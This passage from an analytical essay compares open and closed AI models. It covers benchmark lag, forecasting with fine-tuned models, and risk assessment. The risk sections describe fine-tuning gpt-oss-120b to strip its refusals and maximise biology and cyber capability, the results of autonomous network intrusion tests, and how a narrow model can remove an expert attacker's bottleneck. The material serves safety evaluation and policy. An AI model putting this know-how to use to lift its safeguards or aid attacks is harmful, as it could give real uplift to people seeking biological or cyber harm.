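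This explanation fits the evidence on practice, but it may not account for the whole difference. The private benchmarks also test different things. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category are private, and open models were furthest behind there. Testers with private questions often run open models through outside providers to keep the questions secret, and a provider's faulty set-up can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, FrontierMath, and the questions from two others, ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, had passed through companies' servers during testing. Both kinds of exposure could have helped closed models.

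The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to pass early by luck. That would make open models' lag look longer than it is on both public and private tests.

Many benchmarks also lack scores for some important models. The analysts had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether each gap was still meaningful and overruled it in several cases. Adding scores from other sources could introduce other errors. In the comments, a reader pointed out that Opus 4.6 scored 63% on ARC-AGI-2 in the American government's test, but about 69% in the official one. Placing an open model's score from the government's test on the official timeline would make the model look further behind than it is.

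| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
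| AISI, mid-2026 | Long cybersecurity tasks | 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different skills and dates. None is close to zero, and the lag tends to be longer on tests that are harder to practise for or take longer to complete.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models* finds that it was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI finds that the gap in cybersecurity has narrowed to 4–7 months, from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Raschka's figures for the lag at release rise and fall: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. These findings are weak evidence for predicting when, or whether, open models will catch up.

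The choice of benchmarks can itself create a trend. Once the best open and closed models all score close to 100% on an old test, the gap on that test disappears even if the closed models are still improving on other tasks. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* (2026) therefore divides the years since 2022 into eras and starts with the benchmarks that defined the frontier in the first era.

A lag in months also doesn't show how far apart two models are in ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 14 points above Ergo on Raschka's index, and their lags differ by 84 days. Claude Fable 5.2 is 31 points above Kimi, which is 93 days behind. When the frontier is moving faster, the same lag means a bigger gap in ability.

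All of these estimates give the age of the closed models that today's open models can match. A forecaster usually wants to know when open models will match today's closed ones, and that gap will differ from the past one if either side speeds up or slows down. None of the estimates is specific to small models. A forecaster interested in those could use Raschka's method but count only open models below a certain size, preferably with private tests.

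### When the fall in cost is real

A fine-tuned small model can save money on a particular job, as one did for Preply's grammar annotation. A forecast of how soon companies will automate that job should use the tuned model's price. Readers who have learned to distrust these comparisons may overlook such savings and assume that every cheap model was just trained to score well on the benchmark.

Whether such savings spread through the economy depends partly on how often each task comes up. The hypothetical invoice firm pays $0.10 per 1,000 invoices with its tuned model and $4.00 with the frontier system. If a training run costs $500, about what Snorkel AI quotes for rLLM-FinQA-4B, the firm recovers that sum after about 128,000 invoices. Preparing the training examples would add to the cost, and might cost much more than the run itself. A task that comes up a few hundred times a year would never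 save enough to cover these costs, so one general model that can do thousands of rare tasks has economic value that no single benchmark measures.

Prices also fall without any tuning. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only four months older on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, at a fraction of the cost. According to the newsletter Interconnects, prices generally drop sharply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A forecast that tracks only the lag will miss those price drops. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* argues that an open model as good as Claude Sonnet 4.5 can be good enough for an experienced developer who checks the code, however far ahead the frontier has moved.

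Small fine-tuned models can bring real savings, but some of those savings aren't new. RoBERTa, which beat GPT-5.4 at relation extraction after fine-tuning, dates from 2019, so a forecaster shouldn't count its advantage as a recent gain in efficiency.

### Using tuned models to predict larger ones

Tuned models can also improve forecasts if the forecaster measures and removes the effect of fine-tuning. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this for tasks that show emergence, where models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain level of pretraining and then start to improve. Emergence is difficult to forecast because scores below the threshold give no sign of the coming improvement.

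Snell and colleagues measured a model's general level by its pretraining loss $L$, its average error in predicting ordinary text, where lower is better. They described accuracy with a simple bent line:

$$\text{accuracy} = A \max(E - L, 0) + B$$

$B$ is the accuracy of a model that has not yet learned the task, $E$ is the loss at which accuracy begins to rise, and $A$ is how fast it rises after that. Fine-tuning on the task raised $E$, so accuracy began to rise in weaker models, and more examples raised $E$ further. This shift makes a small tuned model look like a much larger untuned one.

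They then estimated how the threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$E(D) = k (\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Here $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are numbers fitted to the results. To predict when untuned models will manage the task, the forecaster reduces $D$ to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. With invented figures, and $\alpha$ set to 1 for simplicity, the procedure looks like this:

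| Examples of the task | Loss at which models begin to beat guessing |
|---|---|
| 6,000, by fine-tuning | 2.30 |
| 600, by fine-tuning | 2.15 |
| 60, by fine-tuning | 2.00 |
| 6, in the prompt | 1.85 (predicted) |

A model with a loss of 2.1 can begin to do the task after training on 600 examples, but it still guesses when given only a prompt. A forecaster could mistake its tuned score for proof that models at this level of pretraining can already do the task without tuning. The method predicts that they will be able to do so only once their loss falls to 1.85.

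Snell and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, where the real threshold was already known. They used partly trained copies of the open model OpenLLaMA, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and based their predictions only on copies that had not reached the threshold. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the real one. In the best cases, they could predict the threshold from models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

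Some researchers doubt that emergence is real. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that progress looks smooth if the tester measures the probability a model assigns to the right answer. Snell and colleagues still found a threshold on MMLU and another multiple-choice test when they measured probabilities. The dispute may not matter to a forecaster, because many practical questions are about whether a model can complete a task at all.

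Forecasting across a fourfold increase in compute doesn't give much warning. Llama 3 70B took about 7.5 times as much pretraining compute as Llama 2 70B, so the method might not have predicted even one generation ahead. The tests were also retrospective and used a single family of models. If current models still score at chance after fine-tuning, there is no threshold to fit, and the forecaster learns only that the ability is probably not close.

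The prediction also assumes that the future model will not have been trained on the task. If its developer includes thousands of similar problems in its training, as many now do, the model will pass the threshold earlier than predicted. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much training on such tasks the next generation of models will get, as well as how much compute.

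## How do these comparisons distort risk assessment?

Companies and governments use test scores to help decide whether a model is safe to release. They want to know how much it would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Testing that directly would be dangerous or illegal, so they use proxies such as questions about laboratory work or security puzzles. Training on similar tasks, prompting and the choice of test also affect these scores, and can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

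### When a matching score overstates the danger

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how their team at OpenAI tuned the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology. On a multiple-choice test of the unwritten know-how behind biological threats, it beat o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time, by one point. Even without this tuning, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 points of a frontier closed model on such questions, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A worried reader might argue as follows:

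1. The cheaper model matches a frontier model on a test of dangerous knowledge.
2. The frontier model would substantially help someone who wanted to cause harm.
3. Models with equal scores on this test give equal help.
4. The cheaper model would therefore be just as dangerous.

The second premise was doubtful in this case. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The third premise also looks weak, because the tuned model trailed o3 on the other three biology tests that OpenAI ran itself. On one of these, which involved finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the tuned model also fell short of human experts.

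A larger doubt about the third premise is whether scores on such tests predict real help at all.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, while the rest had only the internet. The people judging the results did not know who had used a model.

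Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The models' very high scores on biology benchmarks might have led a reader to expect a large benefit. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without.

The models may still have helped, because the trial had too few successes to measure their effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two completion rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the rate or cut it by three-quarters. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results favoured the models. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. More of the people with models also reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers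 tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The records suggest that high test scores brought so little help because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models also often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them.

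The trial is evidence against inferring danger directly from benchmark scores, but only for novices and for models from mid-2025. GPT-5 became available partway through, and much stronger models have come out since. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. But the laboratory was already equipped and some tasks were simplified, so the real work would have been harder.

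They also did not compare models with one another, which a direct test of the third premise would require. Such a test would need three groups, one with only the internet, one with a frontier generalist and one with the tuned model. At a base completion rate of 6.6%, detecting a doubling with 80% power takes roughly 320 people per group. Measuring how far people get, instead of whether they finish, would require fewer people.

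### When an untuned score understates the danger

The opposite error starts from a low score:

1. Evaluators test a general model as released, and it scores low on dangerous tasks.
2. Anyone who misuses the model will use it as released.
3. The model is therefore safe.

The second premise is false for an open-weight model, since anyone with its parameters can train it further. Even a little preparation can raise scores a lot, as it did for the models Wang and Heckel tested on clinical diagnosis. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats ordinary test results as a lower bound on what a model could do in the worst case, and calls for testing deliberately tuned copies before any open release.

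A low score can also reflect refusal rather than inability. As released, gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of open-ended questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. OpenAI's tuned copy scored above the human expert baseline on the same questions, so anyone who took the zero to mean the model lacked the knowledge would have badly underestimated it.

The premise is safer for a closed model, because the company controls access and can monitor use. But an evaluator can still underestimate such a model by giving it a poor prompt or too few tools.

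### Tuning a model to find its worst case

Wallace and colleagues tested the risk directly by fine-tuning the model before evaluating it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on questions from experts and public datasets, and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a contestant breaks into a small system to find hidden text.

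Tuning helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. The gain in biology came partly from answering questions the released model declined and partly from greater skill, including better use of the browser. The tuned model mostly scored below o3 on OpenAI's own tests, but about the same on average across four tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation. The gain on professional-level security puzzles was too small to distinguish from chance. Other approaches, including supervised fine-tuning, added no more than four points.

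Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain to the kind of mistakes gpt-oss made. It misjudged how long commands would take, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising ideas. These are failures of general competence, and the model had already been trained extensively to use tools. The explanation is plausible, and it limits the argument from low scores, because task training should add least when a model has already practised similar work but lacks general competence.

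OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion. METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

In 2026, Thinking Machines did a similar test before releasing the weights of its Inkling models. It ran its own tests, had four independent organisations examine the models, and tuned the models to estimate their worst-case abilities. The company concludes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling would be easier to customise or use for harm, which a comparison of scores alone would miss.

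Both companies asked mainly how much danger their model would add, so their conclusions depend on the models already available. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others, which is cautious when deciding whether to release it, but it also understates the danger from the other models. If every developer shows only that its model adds little to the existing danger, the total can still rise a little with each release, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge.

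Testing a model after fine-tuning can also underestimate risk if the tuning is weak. OpenAI's training data were fairly small and its tools basic, so an attacker with better data and tools might get further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. A low score after serious tuning is much better evidence of safety than a low score without it, but it is still only a lower bound on what the model could do.

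### When one skill is enough

A tuned model that matches the frontier at only one skill can still contribute to serious harm that takes many skills, because a person can supply the others. People who have learned to distrust narrow comparisons may make a different mistake: they assume the model must supply every skill itself and conclude that it is harmless.

Suppose that an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and that a tuned model gives its user a high chance of completing one of them. With invented figures, and treating the steps as independent, the chance of success overall is:

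| User | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| An expert who has a 90% chance at nine steps and 1% at the tenth, which the model raises to 90% | 0.4% | 35% |
| A novice who has a 50% chance at every step, one of which the model raises to 95% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The expert's chance rises ninetyfold, while the novice's only doubles. A narrow model is therefore most dangerous when its one skill is the one a capable person lacks. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm in cybersecurity to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove such bottlenecks.

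*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) covers models that are narrow by design, trained on biological data such as genetic sequences. They would fail almost any test of general ability, but the paper still proposes testing whether someone could tune them to help engineer a pathogen. Their narrowness does little to reduce the risk if the user is a biologist.

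Hong and colleagues' trial can't settle this question, because its participants were novices. The relevant experiment would recruit people who have most of the skills for a harmless but comparable project, give half of them the narrow model, and compare how many in each group finish. Without such evidence, an evaluator should at least say which steps the model helps with and who already has the skills for the other steps.

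### Short puzzles and long attacks

Breadth matters much more if the model has to carry out an attack alone, because it must then plan, keep track of what it has found and recover from its own mistakes. Small differences in reliability also compound over many steps. Two models that succeed at 99% and 95% of individual steps would be only four points apart on a test of single steps. If an attack has 32 steps and the model can't retry any of them, the first would complete it in 72% of attempts and the second in 19%.

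Real agents can retry failed steps, so the gap is usually smaller than this, but AISI's tests show a similar pattern. One of its simulated networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 short tasks, but worse on this network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. In earlier AISI tests, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22, completing all 32 in three of its ten attempts.

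AISI treats the comparison on long tasks as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks security skill or because it loses track of the task. It did not tune the open-weight models or otherwise try to get their best performance, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

The Last Ones is weakly defended and has a route in that its designers put there. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a harder network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

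| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, but that score did not predict that it would fail every attempt at the Zero Energy network. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to treat GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym as a measure of how dangerous it is as an independent attacker, although AISI has not reported a result for GLM-5.3 on Zero Energy.

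The Astra models succeeded in all twelve runs, so their success was not luck. That record is consistent with a true success rate on this network of about 74% or more, but it doesn't show how often the models would break into other networks. AISI also tested them with their cybersecurity safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

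The security company Irregular found uneven results even for a single model. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once but averaged 59% on scenarios that require a complete attack. On real software and hardware, it succeeded on 39% of challenges rated hard and none rated elite. The first figure counts a challenge as solved after one success in several attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with the averages.

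There is very little evidence on how tuned models do on long tasks. Wallace and colleagues tried their puzzle-trained model on five simulated networks, and it solved none of them without hints. Neither did the untuned version or o3, so the networks were too hard to show whether tuning had helped. The model they tuned, gpt-oss-120b, is also not small by the standards of this literature. A better experiment would be to tune a current open-weight model on short puzzles and count how many of the 32 steps of The Last Ones it completes before and after tuning.

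Indirect evidence so far suggests that narrow tuning is not the main way to produce a model that can carry out attacks on its own. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyberattack ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Consistent with this view, general mistakes held back OpenAI's tuned model.

### Rules based on training compute

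Some laws single out models for close scrutiny based on how much computing went into training them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models have extra duties, including testing for and reducing serious risks. Training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about one-fourteenth of that threshold.

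In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on how these rules apply, including to companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such a company takes on a provider's obligations only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. The original developer's own fine-tuning never creates a new model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out, so the one-third test applies only to other companies.

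A narrow course of reinforcement learning usually falls far below the line. The $500 that Snorkel AI quotes for training rLLM-FinQA-4B buys about 200 hours on one chip at $2.50 an hour. Even at a generous 10¹⁵ operations per second, that comes to

$$200 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{20}$$

operations, or 0.1% of what it took to train Llama 3 8B. The limit is 33%.

The largest run that Khatri and colleagues report took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.6 × 10²³ operations at the same assumed speed. That is half of the compute used to train Llama 3 8B, so further training of that model on this scale would pass the limit. It is less than 4% of the compute for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations. The same amount of further training can thus make a company the provider of a new model if it starts from a small one, but leave the company exempt if it starts from a far more capable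 one.

The guidelines consider more than compute. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, with the one-third figure as an indication. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that the assessment is case by case and that the Commission has broad discretion in judging whether a model matches the most advanced ones. A regulator could therefore act on a small modification that made a model much more dangerous. But someone would first have to notice the increased danger, and a company below the threshold has little reason to look for it.

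The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate its training compute before training starts and can't lower the figure by choosing a favourable test. A Commission spokesperson quoted by The Stack also argued that companies can easily check whether the rules cover them, and that a business making a small change shouldn't carry the full burden. Preply's grammar model, for example, would be no safer if the company had to file the same paperwork as a frontier developer.

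Research also supports the compute threshold. When every model gets the same practice, scores closely follow pretraining compute, and Oh and Gobet found that even after tuning, size still matters a great deal on new kinds of task. If the main danger is a model that can carry out a long attack alone, compute is a reasonable first guide to which models need testing.

Training compute is a poor guide to the danger from a single skill. A small model tuned to supply the one step that an expert lacks could stay well below every threshold. Thresholds also count only training compute, but extra attempts at the time of use can make up for some lack of ability. Wallace and colleagues estimate that their model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles, which is feasible for an attacker working in private but risky on a live network, where defenders might notice. As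 training methods improve, a given level of ability will take less compute, so a fixed threshold will miss more of the models it was meant to catch.

The main alternative is to base rules on what a model can do. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level for cybersecurity this way. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. No score on short puzzles could show that a model meets that definition. But a developer can apply the definition only once the model exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers tried.

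The two approaches work better together. Compute can determine which developers must run demanding tests before release, and the results, including those from tuned copies of any open-weight model, can determine which safeguards they need. Small models for hazardous fields, such as those trained on genetic sequences, would need a separate rule that applies regardless of size. These measures wouldn't stop an attacker from tuning a model in secret, so the original developer has to do the testing before releasing the weights.
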